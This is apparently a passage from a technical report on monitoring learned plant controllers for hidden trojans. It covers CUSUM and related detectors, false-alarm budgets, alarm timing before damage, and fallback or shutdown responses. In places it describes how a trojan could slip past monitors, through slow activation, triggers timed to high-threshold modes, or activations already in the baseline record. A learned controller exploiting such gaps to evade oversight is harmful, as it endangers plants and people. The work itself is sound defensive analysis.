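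An engineer can remove the correlation between residuals by subtracting 0.9 times the previous residual from each new one, which statisticians call whitening. The remaining noise is independent from second to second, so h = ln(G) holds again. But whitening shrinks a lasting shift to a tenth of its size and the noise only to 0.44 of its size. A 1σ shift becomes 0.23 standard deviations of the whitened residual and provides 0.026 nats of evidence per reading, a nineteenth of the original 0.5. Whitening therefore restores the guarantee but doesn't shorten the 7-minute delay, because correlated readings contain less evidence. *Quickest Change Detection in the Presence of a Nuisance Change* (Lau and Tay, 2019) cites a proof that CUSUM remains optimal for some kinds of dependent data, including autoregressive processes like this one, so a different test is unlikely to recover much.

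Sudden jumps are easier to detect. The previous residual is still normal in the second when the trojan activates, so the subtraction does not reduce the shift. A jump of 10 points is more than 11 standard deviations of the whitened residual, and a limit on single readings catches it immediately. A trojan that opened the valve gradually over several minutes would not trigger that limit.

Whitening also depends on the estimated correlation. If the true correlation rises to 0.95 in certain weather while the scatter stays the same, the whitened residuals will still be correlated. A CUSUM set for one false alarm a day would then produce about one an hour.

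### Changing the threshold

Plants run in different modes, such as start-up, low load and full load, and the operator can set a threshold for each. *An RL-Based Adaptive Detection Strategy to Secure Cyber-Physical Systems* (Koley, Adhikary and Dey, 2021) describes earlier work that calculates a threshold for each operating region in advance and selects one according to the plant's current region. Each mode then needs its own record of normal readings. A plant that starts up twice a year, for six hours each time, collects only 12 hours of start-up data a year. An attacker who knows the thresholds can also choose a trigger that occurs in the mode with the highest one. Start-up would also suit the attacker because it is one of the times, along with shutdown, when alarms may overload operators (Energy Institute, *Alarm handling*, 2011).

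Koley and colleagues use reinforcement learning to train a policy that chooses the threshold and the length of the test window at each step. The policy maximises a weighted detection rate minus a weighted false alarm rate, with a cap on false alarms. During training, another learned policy simulates an attacker by adding false data to the signals between plant and controller. This trains the detector to catch network intruders, which is a different problem from detecting a controller that issues harmful commands itself. The choice of threshold also depends on current measurements, which a slow trojan gradually changes. The operator would also have to check this additional learned component for tampering.

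*Distributionally Robust Tuning of Anomaly Detectors in Cyber-Physical Systems with Stealthy Attacks* (Renganathan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2019) keeps a fixed threshold but doesn't assume a particular noise distribution. As in the standard test, the residual is squared and divided by its variance, or by the covariance matrix if there are several outputs. Chebyshev's inequality limits how often the result can exceed a given value, whatever the distribution with that variance. For p outputs, a threshold of p/A therefore keeps the false alarm rate at or below A per reading. In the paper's example, with two outputs and A = 5%, the threshold is 40, compared with 6.0 for the standard test.

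The simulations included 100,000 trials with normally distributed noise and another 100,000 with heavy-tailed noise, which produces more extreme values. The standard test's false alarm rate was 5% with normal noise and 29.81% with heavy tails, while the robust test's rates were 0% and 0.83%. Heavy tails alone can hardly explain the 29.81%, because a residual with this kind of tail (a Student's t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom) and the stated variance would exceed the standard limit only about 6% of the time. The simulated noise probably also varied more than the detector assumed. The result is still relevant to plants because their residuals often vary more when the load is changing, but the robust test's guarantee doesn't hold in that case either.

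Renganathan and colleagues point out that the higher threshold also lets an attacker do more without raising an alarm. If false alarms must be rare, the threshold becomes too high to use. One false alarm a day in the tank means A = 1/86,400, which puts the limit at 294σ, or 588 points of valve opening, while the valve's full range is 100 points. Renganathan and colleagues suggest that knowing more about the noise, for example that it is symmetric or has a single peak, would allow a lower threshold.

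### Treating a load change as harmless

Lau and Tay include the load change in the test and call it a nuisance change. They model the readings with four distributions, for normal and faulty operation before and after the load change. For each possible starting time of the fault within a window, the test takes the larger of two likelihoods, one for a fault at the old load and one for a fault at the new load. It divides this by the highest likelihood under normal operation, allowing for a load change at any moment since that starting time. A rise in demand fits normal operation well, so the ratio stays low.

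With a threshold of b, the mean time between false alarms is at least e^b/2, no matter when the load changes. A threshold of 12.1 therefore keeps false alarms to at most one a day on average. To first order, the worst-case average delay is at most b divided by the smallest of the four divergences between a faulty distribution and a normal one. Suppose higher demand biases the tank's residual by 0.4σ and a trojan adds 1σ at any demand. The hardest pair to separate is an active trojan at low demand and normal operation at high demand, which are 0.6σ apart. Their divergence is 0.18 nats, so the delay is about 67 seconds, compared with 23 at constant load. If the trojan shifts the readings exactly as a load change does, the divergence is zero and the test cannot separate them. This is the case for a detector that looks only at the tank's valve opening.

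A simpler approach is to run one CUSUM to detect a load change and, once it raises an alarm, start another tuned to faults under the new load. Lau and Tay show that if a fault resembles a load change, the detector switches to the wrong reference and may never detect the fault.

They tested their method on vibration data from real motor bearings. The test signals joined recordings of undamaged bearings at motor loads of 1 and then 2 horsepower, followed by a damaged bearing at 2 horsepower. The statistic stayed low through the load change and rose quickly after the damage. The method detected the damage only 1 to 4 readings sooner than the rival methods, because the damaged bearing's vibrations were so different from normal ones. The experiment had a single change between two known loads and used recordings of the fault to build the model, whereas a tank's demand changes all day and the operator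 has no recordings of the trojan.

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) needs no fault model. Its monitor measures how far each new output lies from a model's prediction and ranks that error among errors from normal operation. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely. The monitor starts a score at 1 and, after each reading, multiplies it by a factor that averages 1 in normal operation but grows if the ranks keep landing at one end of the scale. The chance that the score ever reaches c in normal operation is at most 1/c. A Shiryaev-Roberts version controls the mean time between false alarms instead.

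The method adapts to a new load by estimating how much more common each kind of input has become and weighting the stored errors to match. In the tank, it would then compare readings during high demand mainly with those from earlier periods of high demand. On a medical-spending dataset with a mild change in the inputs, the unweighted version raised unnecessary alarms and the weighted one did not. On three datasets where the relation between inputs and outputs changed, the weighted version took 116 to 190 readings on average to raise the alarm, compared with 537 to 803 for a test that tracks how often predictions miss their intended range. Both had the same limit on false alarms.

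All of these tests involved prediction models, not controllers. The false alarm guarantee also assumes independent readings before and after the load change. The corrected theory from Prinster and colleagues requires that a new reading does not depend on the order of the past ones. The tank's correlated residual breaks this condition because each new value depends more on the latest reading than on earlier ones.

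The method also runs a second monitor on the inputs alone to find the cause of an alarm. An alarm from only the main monitor would suggest that the relation between inputs and outputs has changed, while alarms from both would suggest unfamiliar inputs. A trojan inside a policy may set off both, because the policy contained the harmful response all along and activation means that the inputs have reached a region they had not visited before. The diagnosis would then be the same as for normal load variation, such as the first cold week of the year.

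### Disturbance or attack?

In the 2016 workshop paper *On the Feasibility of Distinguishing Between Process Disturbances and Intrusions*, Iturbe, Camacho and colleagues studied the problem on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant modelled on a real one, with 41 measurements and 12 commands. One of its built-in disturbances is the loss of feed A, a raw material. An attacker who closes the valve on that feed produces almost the same fall in measured flow, and in both cases the plant eventually shuts itself down because the liquid level in one vessel is too low.

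The team modeled normal operation from 30 simulated runs using principal component analysis, which reduces many related variables to a few combinations. The model gives two statistics for each record, one measuring unusual values of those combinations and the other measuring variation they do not explain. The detector raised an alarm when three consecutive records exceeded a statistic's 99% limit. The team then identified the variables that contributed most to the alarm. They did this for two copies of the data, one recorded at the controller and one at the plant, because their attacker was on the network between them and could alter signals in either direction.

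The detector caught all four kinds of event, in ten runs each:

| Event | Detection | Main variables at the controller | Main variables at the plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of feed A | Almost immediate | Flow of A | Flow of A |
| Attacker closes the valve | Almost immediate | Flow of A | Valve |
| Attacker sets the flow reading to zero | Almost immediate | Flow of A | Flow of A and valve |
| Attacker blocks commands to the valve | Almost an hour | None clear | None clear |

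The controller's data alone could not separate the lost feed from the closed valve or the falsified reading. Comparing the two copies separated them, except when the attacker blocked the commands and left the valve at its last position. Iturbe and colleagues report how quickly the detector caught the events but not how often it raised an alarm in normal runs. At 2,000 records an hour, three exceedances in a row would occur about once in three weeks for each statistic if the records were independent. If each exceedance had a 0.8 probability of being followed by another, as in the earlier example, there would be about 60 such episodes a day.

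A trojan inside the controller would not make the two copies differ, but the command and observer residuals would help distinguish it from a shortage of feed A. When feed A runs out, the flow is lower than the valve opening predicts, so the observer residual shifts while the commands still follow the controller's usual pattern. When a trojan closes the valve, the commands deviate from that pattern but the observer residual does not shift. The reference for the commands must already cover shortages of feed A, or the controller's legitimate reaction to a shortage would also look like a trojan.

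### How many alarms can operators investigate?

Alarm-management guidance limits how many false alarms are acceptable. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) sets a target of about one alarm every ten minutes for each operator console and rates more than two in ten minutes as poor. It gives about ten minutes as the expected time for an operator to evaluate an alarm, correct the problem and see the process return to normal. The target amounts to 144 alarms a day, which the trade association EEMUA also recommends. The Energy Institute gives much higher averages for real consoles, at 1,200 a day in oil and gas, 1,500 in petrochemicals and 2,000 in power generation. According to its *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* (2016), meeting EEMUA's recommendations may mean cutting alarms by an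 order of magnitude.

The trojan detector can use only a small part of the daily target of 144 alarms. The IChemE Safety Centre also recommends that the ten most frequent alarms together make up less than 1% of the total. On a console that meets the daily target, this allows each of the ten about one alarm a week. A detector with one false alarm a day would be among the most frequent alarms on the console.

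Investigating a possible trojan also takes longer than ten minutes, because someone has to check the load records, the reference model and the controller. Almost all of these investigations will find no trojan. If a trojan activates once in ten years and the detector raises one false alarm a week, there are about 520 false alarms for each true one. Operators who get too many alarms may start to ignore them. The Energy Institute gives the example of a gas plant in Australia where explosions killed two people in 1998. Investigators found that the plant's operators, who had 300 to 400 alarms a day, routinely ignored them.

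One false alarm a week is therefore a reasonable upper limit for the whole console. If the operators run detectors on 50 control loops, each loop can have only about one false alarm a year. False alarms must be rarer still if an alarm shuts the plant down automatically, because a false shutdown is expensive. The table shows what these limits mean for a CUSUM on one loop, for a 1σ shift at one reading a second.

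| False alarms per loop | Threshold for independent readings | Delay, independent readings | Delay, correlation of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One a day | 11.4 | 23 s | 7 min |
| One a week | 13.3 | 27 s | 8 min |
| One a year | 17.3 | 35 s | 11 min |

Correlation delays detection far more than a stricter limit on false alarms does. An operator who wants faster detection should therefore improve the load model first, because a better model can remove part of the correlation.

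Confirming that a detector meets its limit on false alarms takes a long record of normal operation. Even if false alarms come at a steady rate, a record with none shows with 95% confidence only that the mean time between them is longer than a third of the record. Showing that a loop has less than one a year therefore takes at least three years without a false alarm, and a new version of the controller may change the commands enough to make the old record useless. Load variation also makes the rate unsteady. A detector that averages one false alarm a week over a year could have all 52 in one cold week, and operators would probably switch it off by the third day of that week.

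### When the clean data contain the trojan

Because of correlation and load variation, the operator has to set the threshold from a record of supposedly normal operation, but the trojan may have activated during that record. The trigger from the earlier example, which would occur by chance about once in 37 days, has a 91% chance of occurring at least once in 90 days of data.

A short activation in the record barely changes the estimated average and standard deviation. If a trojan that adds 2 points is active for 10% of the record, the average moves by 0.2 points and the standard deviation rises by about 4%. The threshold is much more sensitive to an activation. Suppose the trojan was active for five minutes, the level rose by 150 millimetres, and the staff blamed a surge in demand. The CUSUM would reach about 150 in those five minutes. An operator who sets the threshold just high enough to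 avoid alarms in the record would choose about 150, and the next activation of the same size would take five minutes to detect instead of 23 seconds.

If the trojan was active for the whole record, its commands become the reference. The detector would then raise an alarm when the trigger disappears and the controller returns to normal.

Most of the largest excursions in the record are probably real load changes, so deleting them all would avoid the inflated threshold but make it too low, and the false alarms would return. Before deciding whether to keep a large excursion, the operator has to explain it with evidence that doesn't come from the controller, such as production schedules, laboratory results or weather records. Data from before the learned controller was installed can't contain its trojan, so they are safer for modeling the plant's response, but the command reference still depends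 on the suspect record.

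## Does the alarm come before the damage?

An alarm protects a plant only if enough time remains to act on it. After a trojan activates, the detector needs time to collect evidence, an operator or a computer has to decide what to do, a valve has to move, and the process has to react to the valve. All of this must fit into the time to damage:

detection delay + decision time + actuator time + process lag < time to damage

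Safety engineers use a similar quantity, the process safety time, when they design protective systems. It is the time between a failure that could lead to a hazardous event and the event itself, if no protective system acts. Engineers estimate it for each failure they can foresee, such as a valve that sticks open. For a trojan, the failure is the activation, and this time is harder to estimate because a trojan can combine valve movements that would hardly ever occur together by accident.

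People tend to forget the process lag. If a column's temperature takes three minutes to react to a valve, an alarm two minutes before the temperature reaches its limit is too late, even if the valve moves immediately. Apart from detection, the human decision usually takes the longest. The IChemE Safety Centre allows about ten minutes for an operator's whole response to an alarm.

### How long the tank allows

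In the example tank, an excess of e points causes an overflow after 1,600/e seconds, which is 160 seconds for 10 points, 80 seconds for 20 points and 1,600 seconds (about 27 minutes) for 1 point.

At a threshold of 17.3, which gives one false alarm a year, the formula for a CUSUM's detection delay gives about 34.5 × σ²/e² seconds for a test on the commands, where σ is the scatter of the commands in points. The table uses σ = 2 for a monitor that allows for the outflow and σ = 10 for one that records only the valve opening.

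| Excess opening | Overflow | Alarm, 2-point scatter | Alarm, 10-point scatter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 80 s | 1 s | 9 s |
| 10 points | 160 s | 2 s | 35 s |
| 5 points | 320 s | 6 s | 138 s |
| 2 points | 800 s | 35 s | 863 s |
| 1 point | 1,600 s | 138 s | 3,453 s |

These figures are calculated for an invented tank, not measured. They assume independent, normally distributed readings and a CUSUM tuned to the exact size of the shift. With 2-point scatter, the alarm for a 1-point excess comes after about 140 seconds, more than 24 minutes before the overflow. With 10-point scatter, it comes about half an hour after the overflow. The finer random-walk calculation moves that alarm up to about 2,200 seconds, which is still after the overflow.

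Even a model that includes the outflow can give results close to those for a 10-point scatter, because correlation between residuals has much the same effect as extra scatter. With a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring residuals, a 2-point scatter acts like one of 8.7 points in a test that has to average over many readings. An operator with an imperfect load model could easily end up closer to the right-hand column than to the middle one.

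### Why the alarm is late for small shifts

Halving the excess quadruples the detection delay but only doubles the time to overflow. As the excess shrinks, the delay must therefore overtake the time to damage at some point. The two are equal when

1,600/e = 34.5 × σ²/e², or e = 0.0216 × σ²

With a scatter of 10 points, this gives a limit of 2.2 points of excess, which the finer calculation lowers to about 1.5. Below the limit, monitoring the commands alone gives an alarm that is late on average. With a scatter of 2 points, the first calculation gives a limit of 0.09 points, and a trojan that small would need about five hours to fill the tank. The limit is proportional to the square of the scatter, so a load model that halves the scatter cuts the limit to a quarter.

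These limits allow no time to respond after the alarm. If the response takes R seconds, the condition becomes 34.5 × σ²/e² + R < 1,600/e, and large excesses can now violate it as well as small ones. The next table shows which trojans the command test catches early enough for three response times. The shortest could be the time it takes to switch automatically to a fallback controller and move the valve.

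| Response time | 2-point scatter | 10-point scatter |
|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 0.09 points or more | 2.2 points or more |
| 1 minute | 0.09 to 26 points | 2.4 to 24 points |
| 10 minutes | 0.09 to 2.6 points | None |

The last cell shows that, with 10-point scatter, an operator who needs ten minutes after an alarm from the command test can't prevent an overflow at any constant excess. The time between alarm and overflow is longest, at only about three minutes, for an excess of about 4.3 points. It is shorter for smaller excesses because the alarm comes too late, and for larger ones because the tank fills too fast.

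A better detector would not help an operator much with the larger trojans. Any excess above 2.7 points overflows the tank in less than ten minutes, so even an alarm at the moment of activation would leave too little time to respond, and protection against those trojans has to be automatic.

### Slow trojans and the level alarm

The level test covers the small excesses that the command test misses. An ordinary high-level alarm at 1,000 millimetres sounds when the level has risen halfway to the overflow. It uses half of the available time at any excess, because the times to the alarm and to the overflow are both proportional to 1/e. For a 1-point excess, the alarm sounds after 800 seconds and leaves another 800, a little more than an operator needs. For the same excess, the 14-millimetre limit on the closed-loop residual from the earlier comparison triggers an alarm after 56 seconds and leaves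 almost 26 minutes.

Demand also disturbs the level much less than it disturbs the valve. A working controller moves the valve to keep the level steady, so the swings that give the commands a 10-point scatter mostly cancel out in the level. If load changes made the operator widen the limit from 14 to 100 millimetres, the alarm would still come after only a quarter of the time to overflow.

The level test works in the tank because the harm builds up in a quantity the plant measures. In a reactor, a hot spot between two thermometers can damage the catalyst while both readings stay normal. The level test also depends on the level reading being accurate and the trojan holding its excess steady.

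### Commands that cannot be undone

Some commands cause damage immediately. A controller might open a drain that empties a tank into a river, or drop a whole charge of catalyst into a reactor. A test that needs several readings will raise the alarm too late, and even a test that needs only one reading will raise it after the command has gone out.

The shift must be about 5.9σ for a single reading to reach a threshold of 17.3 on average. That is 12 points of valve opening when the scatter is 2 points, and 59 points when it is 10. Because only one reading counts, accumulating evidence doesn't help, and a fixed limit on single readings is the best available test.

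To prevent the damage, the monitor would have to intercept each irreversible command between the controller and the actuator and check it before letting it through. A delay of a second or two does little harm if the command is one the plant issues once a shift, such as dropping catalyst, but it would worsen control in a loop that adjusts a valve every second. An engineer can therefore hold the irreversible commands for checking and use the sequential tests for those the plant can recover from.

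### Timing in a simulated chemical plant

The best-known timing experiment is in *Attacks Against Process Control Systems* (Cárdenas, Amin and colleagues, 2011). It used a simplified version of the Tennessee Eastman process, the simulated chemical plant on which Iturbe and colleagues compared disturbances with intrusions. Gases react in a 122-cubic-metre vessel to form a liquid product. The vessel normally runs at 2,700 kilopascals, and pressure above 3,000 is unsafe because it could damage the equipment or cause an explosion. The plant had ordinary controllers, and the attacker falsified one sensor at a time.

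The most harmful attack replaced the pressure reading with the lowest value the sensor could report, so the controller turned down the purge valve, which lets gas out of the vessel. The real pressure rose past 3,000 kilopascals after about 20 hours. Similar attacks on the production rate and on the concentration of one gas never made the plant unsafe. Freezing a sensor at its last reading for 20 hours also never made it unsafe in 20 runs.

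The detector used a linear model to predict each reading from the commands. A CUSUM then added up the absolute prediction errors, after subtracting from each a constant slightly larger than the normal average error (4.1 kilopascals for the pressure), so that the sum fell back towards zero in normal operation. This test doesn't require a probability distribution for the attack. Its detection delay grows in proportion to the threshold, as the standard CUSUM's does, and Cárdenas and colleagues found that raising the threshold reduced false alarms exponentially.

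The detector could use high thresholds because the plant took at least ten hours to become unsafe. With these thresholds, it found attacks "within a couple of hours". In one run, the attacker halved the pressure reading from about hour 10, and the alarm came at 10.7 hours. Without a response, the pressure reached 3,000 kilopascals at 23.2 hours, so detection took only about a twentieth of the time to damage.

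In 1,000 simulated 40-hour runs without an attack, a total of 4.6 years of operation, the detector raised no false alarms. This shows with 95% confidence that the mean time between false alarms was longer than about 18 months. With thresholds ten times lower, there were 220 false alarms in as many runs, or about one every eight days. But the linear model is accurate only near the plant's steady state, and the simulation restarted every 40 hours, so the experiment provides little evidence about seasonal load changes.

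The 20 hours probably apply to a trojan too, because the harm came from the purge valve, which a trojan could turn down without falsifying any reading. The detection delay does not, because the prediction errors, like the tank's observer residual, stay normal when the plant carries out a malicious command.

#### The full model is faster

Twenty hours is also a generous deadline. Krotofil and Cárdenas (2013), in *Resilience of Process Control Systems to Cyber-Physical Attacks*, repeated this kind of attack on the full Tennessee Eastman model, which has 41 measurements and 18 ordinary controllers. They kept the false readings within the range that each sensor reaches during a strong natural disturbance. Many of these attacks pushed the plant past a safety limit, which triggers an automatic shutdown. Shutdown took from about 20 minutes, for a false reading of the reactor temperature or of one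 feed, to about 8 hours, for a falsely low pressure reading. One attack that instead pushed a flow reading to the end of its full range shut the plant down in 8 minutes.

Eight minutes is less than the ten an operator needs, so no detector could have helped a human prevent that shutdown. The simulation recorded 100 readings an hour, and at this rate a CUSUM needs a threshold of 13.7 to limit false alarms to one a year. The table shows the smallest lasting shift, in standard deviations of the residual, for which the alarm would on average come in time. Like the tank calculation, this one assumes independent readings.

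| Time to shutdown | Readings | Smallest shift, immediate response | Smallest shift, 10-minute response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 minutes | 13 | 1.4σ | None |
| 20 minutes | 33 | 0.9σ | 1.3σ |
| 8 hours | 800 | 0.2σ | 0.2σ |

A plant that recorded data every second would collect more readings, but neighbouring readings would be more alike, so the evidence would increase by a smaller factor than the number of readings.

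Iturbe and colleagues come closest to testing a malicious command with a known deadline. Their detector almost immediately caught an attacker who closed the valve on feed A. In the simulation by Krotofil and Cárdenas, losing that feed shuts the plant down in just under 8 hours. If the two simulations behave alike, the alarm came nearly 8 hours before the plant would have shut down. However, the detector's false alarm rate is unknown, and a trojan that controlled several valves directly might shut the plant down sooner than a false reading, which acts only through the ordinary controllers.

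### Detectors that know the deadline

A CUSUM with a fixed threshold takes as long to raise the alarm when the tank is nearly full as when it is half empty, though the first case is much more urgent. Akowuah and Kong (2021), in *Real-Time Adaptive Sensor Attack Detection in Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, designed a CUSUM that changes its sensitivity with the time left before a detection deadline, the earliest time at which a sensor value could enter an unsafe range. It estimates this deadline at every step by assuming that the current reading changes at the fastest rate seen in clean data.

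The detector adjusts its sensitivity by changing the drift, the constant that a CUSUM subtracts from each residual before adding it to the sum. A small drift makes the sum rise faster after an attack, but also makes it climb by chance more often. Akowuah and Kong measured the delay for many drift values in advance and stored the results in a table. While the system runs, the detector looks up a drift that meets the current deadline.

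In the tank, a CUSUM tuned to a 1σ shift has a drift of 0.5σ. With a threshold of 11.4, halving the drift shortens the delay for a 1σ trojan from about 23 seconds to about 15, but false alarms come a little more than an hour apart instead of about a week. The shorter delay justifies the extra false alarms if the level is already at 1,150 millimetres, but not if it is at 800.

The two researchers tested the method on about two and a half hours of sensor data from a car, to which they added six kinds of artificial attack. The adaptive detector raised its alarm before the deadline of 5 seconds after each attack began, while a detector that summed errors over a fixed window missed the deadline every time. The fixed-window detector could raise an alarm only at the end of a window, so the window's length largely determined whether it met the deadline.

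The design needs two changes to handle a trojan. First, the deadline should be calculated from the valve's full range and the size of the tank, which an attacker can't change, instead of the fastest change in clean data, which a trojan can exceed. If the tank's level never rose faster than 0.5 millimetres a second in normal operation, the estimated deadline at 800 millimetres would be 800 seconds, but a trojan that opened the valve fully when the outflow required 40% would overflow the tank in 27 seconds. Second, the operator has to subtract the response time from the deadline before looking up the drift, because damage may begin at the deadline.

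#### Lower thresholds when more is at stake

*Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments* (Ghafouri, Abbas and colleagues, 2016) varies the detection threshold according to the damage an attack would do at each hour. It models the choice of thresholds as a game between a defender, who sets them, and an attacker, who knows them and starts at the worst time for the defender. The defender's loss is the sum of the damage before detection, the cost of investigating false alarms, and a charge for each change of threshold.

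One test of this used a water network where an attack's hourly damage was proportional to demand. The best fixed threshold gave a detection delay of 6 hours. The worst attack against it started at hour 9 and did 99 units of damage, and the total loss was 181.86. The best varying thresholds allowed a delay of 23 hours during the first 11 hours of the day, 1 hour around the peak in demand, and 3 hours for most of the rest. The worst attack then did 39 units of damage, and the total loss fell to 138.88.

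Excluding damage, costs were 83 units for the fixed threshold and 100 for the varying ones, including the charges for changing them. The saving came from moving false alarms to the hours when an early alarm was worth most, not from reducing their number. There were also too many false alarms for a real control room. At 8 units each, the fixed threshold's 83 units correspond to about ten a day.

For a trojan, the game probably overestimates what the attacker can do and oversimplifies the damage. An attacker who fixed the trigger during training can't react to thresholds that the operator sets later, unless a new version of the controller carries a new trigger. The game also assumes that damage adds up hour by hour, which fits lost water better than an overflow, where no damage occurs until the water reaches the top of the tank. The tank's threshold should therefore depend on how full it is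 as well as on the time of day.

### Limiting the chance of a late alarm

All the delays above are averages, but a test that has to meet a deadline should not be judged by its average delay. If a trojan adds 2.2 points to the tank's valve opening with a scatter of 10 points, the average alarm comes just as the tank overflows, so roughly half of the alarms come too late.

*Sequential detection of transient changes in stochastic-dynamical systems* (Do, Fillatre and Nikiforov, 2015) argues that, for safety-critical plants in general, it matters only whether the alarm comes before the deadline, not how early or late it is. A test can have a good average delay because many of its alarms come very early, even though too many come late. *Performance Bounds for Finite Moving Average Change Detection*, a 2017 paper on satellite navigation, adds that the usual criterion sets no hard limit on the delay.

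The alternative is transient change detection. In *Sequential Detection of Transient Changes*, Nikiforov, Fillatre and Guépié count every alarm after the change has ended as a missed detection, and look for the test that minimizes the worst-case probability of a miss. In a safety-critical plant, the deadline replaces the end of the change as the cutoff. Do and colleagues also replace the mean time between false alarms with a limit on the probability of a false alarm in any period of a given length. They cite Lai's result that a long mean time does not guarantee that this probability is low in every such period.

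Do and colleagues arrive at a finite moving average test, which adds up the most recent readings over a window as long as the deadline and raises an alarm if the sum crosses a threshold. They started from a window-limited CUSUM with a separate threshold for each possible activation time, and optimising those thresholds turned it into the moving average test. They proved that it is the best of this family of tests, but not that it is the best of all tests.

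A simulation compared a moving average with a window-limited CUSUM that has a single threshold. In the simulated water network, an attacker switches off a pump, steals water from a reservoir and falsifies the pressure readings to hide the theft. The attack had to be detected within 8 readings, or 13.3 minutes, and the limit on false alarms applied to any period of 40 minutes. At the same false alarm probability, the moving average missed fewer attacks. The false alarm probabilities ranged from 0.1% to 10% per period. Even the lowest means about one false alarm a month, which is high for one of 50 loops that share an allowance of one a week.

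#### The same idea in the tank

Suppose a trojan adds 5 points of excess opening, the scatter is 10 points and the response takes 20 seconds. The tank overflows after 320 seconds, leaving 300 seconds for the alarm. With one false alarm a year, a CUSUM tuned to this shift takes about 2 minutes on average to raise the alarm, but it misses the deadline in roughly 2 activations out of 1,000. A moving sum of the last 300 readings takes almost 3 minutes on average but misses the deadline in only about 1 activation out of 10,000, so it is the safer test despite being slower on average.

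In exchange, the moving sum is slower to detect other trojans. If the trojan adds 60 points, the tank overflows after 27 seconds and the alarm must come within 7 seconds. The moving sum needs about 15 readings and the CUSUM about 6. To detect trojans of different sizes in time, the operator would need several moving sums with windows of different lengths, each matched to the excess that would fill the tank in that time. The operator would also have to divide the permitted false alarms among them.

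Do and colleagues also assume that the operator knows how the attack changes the readings over time. They defend this for equipment with few settings. A constant-speed pump can only be on or off, so engineers can calculate in advance what switching it will do. They are less confident about foreseeing the type of attack, and in their tests the probability of missing an attack depended heavily on its strength and duration. A controller that sets a valve anywhere between 0 and 100% gives an attacker many more patterns to choose from.

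#### How much time is enough

Tajer and Heydari (2026) show in *Probability-Maximizing Change Detection* that if the window exceeds the average CUSUM delay by a fixed proportion, the chance of an alarm inside it approaches 100% as the limit on false alarms tightens. They don't prove a result for shorter windows, but in their simulations the chance falls as the limit tightens.

At one false alarm a year, their formulas for normally distributed readings give a required window of about 1.7 times the average delay for a 95% chance of an alarm in time, and about 2.7 times for a 99.9% chance. In the tank with 10-point scatter, this raises the smallest excess that the command test can detect in time from 2.2 points to 3.7 points for 95% and 5.9 points for 99.9%. These figures don't include any time for a response.

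Very short windows are much less promising. Tajer and Heydari derived a test for windows of a few readings. It combines the likelihood ratios of the most recent readings and compares the result with a threshold that also depends on those readings. In simulations with a 1σ shift, a two-reading window and a false alarm about every 100 readings, the test succeeded in 19.2% of cases, compared with 17.6% for a limit on single readings and 9.9% for CUSUM.

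CUSUM did worst of the three because its threshold is set on the assumption that more readings will follow. Even the best test missed four changes out of five, at a false alarm rate too high for any control room to accept. With one reading a second and one false alarm allowed a year, a limit on single readings would catch a 1σ shift within two readings in about one of every 100,000 activations. If a trojan can do its damage in two seconds with a shift that small, no test on the commands will stop it, and protection has to come from physical limits on what the valve can do.

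## What should happen when the alarm sounds?

After the detector raises an alarm, the monitor can notify a person, or it can limit or replace the learned controller's commands. It can also switch the valve to a simpler fallback controller that the operator trusts, or stop the inflow through an independent safety system with its own level sensor and shut-off valve. The table compares these responses for the example tank.

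| Response | Time needed | Harm from a false alarm | Where it still works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify an operator | About 10 minutes | An investigation that finds nothing | Excess openings below 2.7 points |
| Limit or replace commands | One second | Slightly worse level control | Wherever the permitted commands are safe |
| Hand over to a fallback | A second to switch, then a minute or two to settle | Loss of the learned controller's savings | States from which the fallback can recover |
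| Shut down | The shut-off valve's closing time | Lost production and a restart | Almost any state, unless stopping is itself dangerous |

### Limiting or replacing commands

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) distinguishes shielding, which rejects or modifies single commands, from switching, which transfers control altogether. A shield for the tank might keep the valve within 6 points (three times the normal scatter) of the opening that the outflow requires. If a trojan commanded an excess of 60 points, the shield would limit it to 6, and the tank would overflow after 267 seconds instead of 27. The shield only delays the overflow, so another response has to follow within those four minutes.

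A stricter shield permits only commands that keep the plant in a safe region. But small fluctuations near the region's edge can switch such a shield on and off rapidly, which wears out the actuator (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026, *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*).

BehaviorGuard's replacement commands depend on the step number instead of the plant's state, so a monitor that replaces commands needs a better source for them. *Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) computes its replacement commands by simulation. Before deployment, it searches a simulator for sequences of events that make the policy fail, exploring most where the policy's reward falls furthest. In a simulated contest between two humanoid robots, where certain moves by the opponent triggered the trojan, the search found a working trigger in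 99.7% of trials, compared with 60.9% for an earlier method with the same limit of 1,000 episodes. In a simulated mobile network whose trojan rarely responded to its trigger, the search succeeded in 73.5% of trials.

During operation, the method checks whether the opponent's move is close to a known trigger. If so, it simulates 500 four-step futures and issues the first command of the best one. This raised the humanoid's win rate under attack from 34.7% to 53.3%. A clean policy won only 47.0%, so the planner must have improved play as well as countered the trojan. With four-legged robots the win rate was only 31.3%, below the 40.3% of the earlier method, which retrains the policy. In the mobile network, where 50 one-step futures were enough, replanning took 26 milliseconds on average on a desktop workstation. That would be fast enough for a plant that needs one command a second.

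The planner does not respond to triggers that the search missed, although an alarm from a sequential test could start it instead. A bigger problem is that its candidate commands are the trojaned policy's own commands with random noise added. Looking four steps ahead is also not enough for the tank, where a 10-point excess raises the level by only 10 millimetres in four seconds. Looking further ahead would not easily help, because the later steps of each simulated future follow the trojaned policy without noise. The operator also needs a trustworthy simulator, which a victim of the poisoned-simulator attack does not have.

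### Why a handover disturbs the plant

Control engineers call a system with a fallback controller a Simplex architecture. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts as a high-performance controller without safety guarantees, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that chooses between them. The fallback should be a different kind of controller, because copies of a learned component can share the same design faults, as *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes.

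The fallback takes over in a state that the plant would rarely reach under the fallback's control, and most fallbacks also have a memory. Suppose the tank's fallback sets the valve opening to a stored value minus 0.2 percentage points for each millimetre that the level is above its target. It also lowers the stored value by 0.0025 points a second for each millimetre above target. In steady operation at 40% opening, the stored value is 40.

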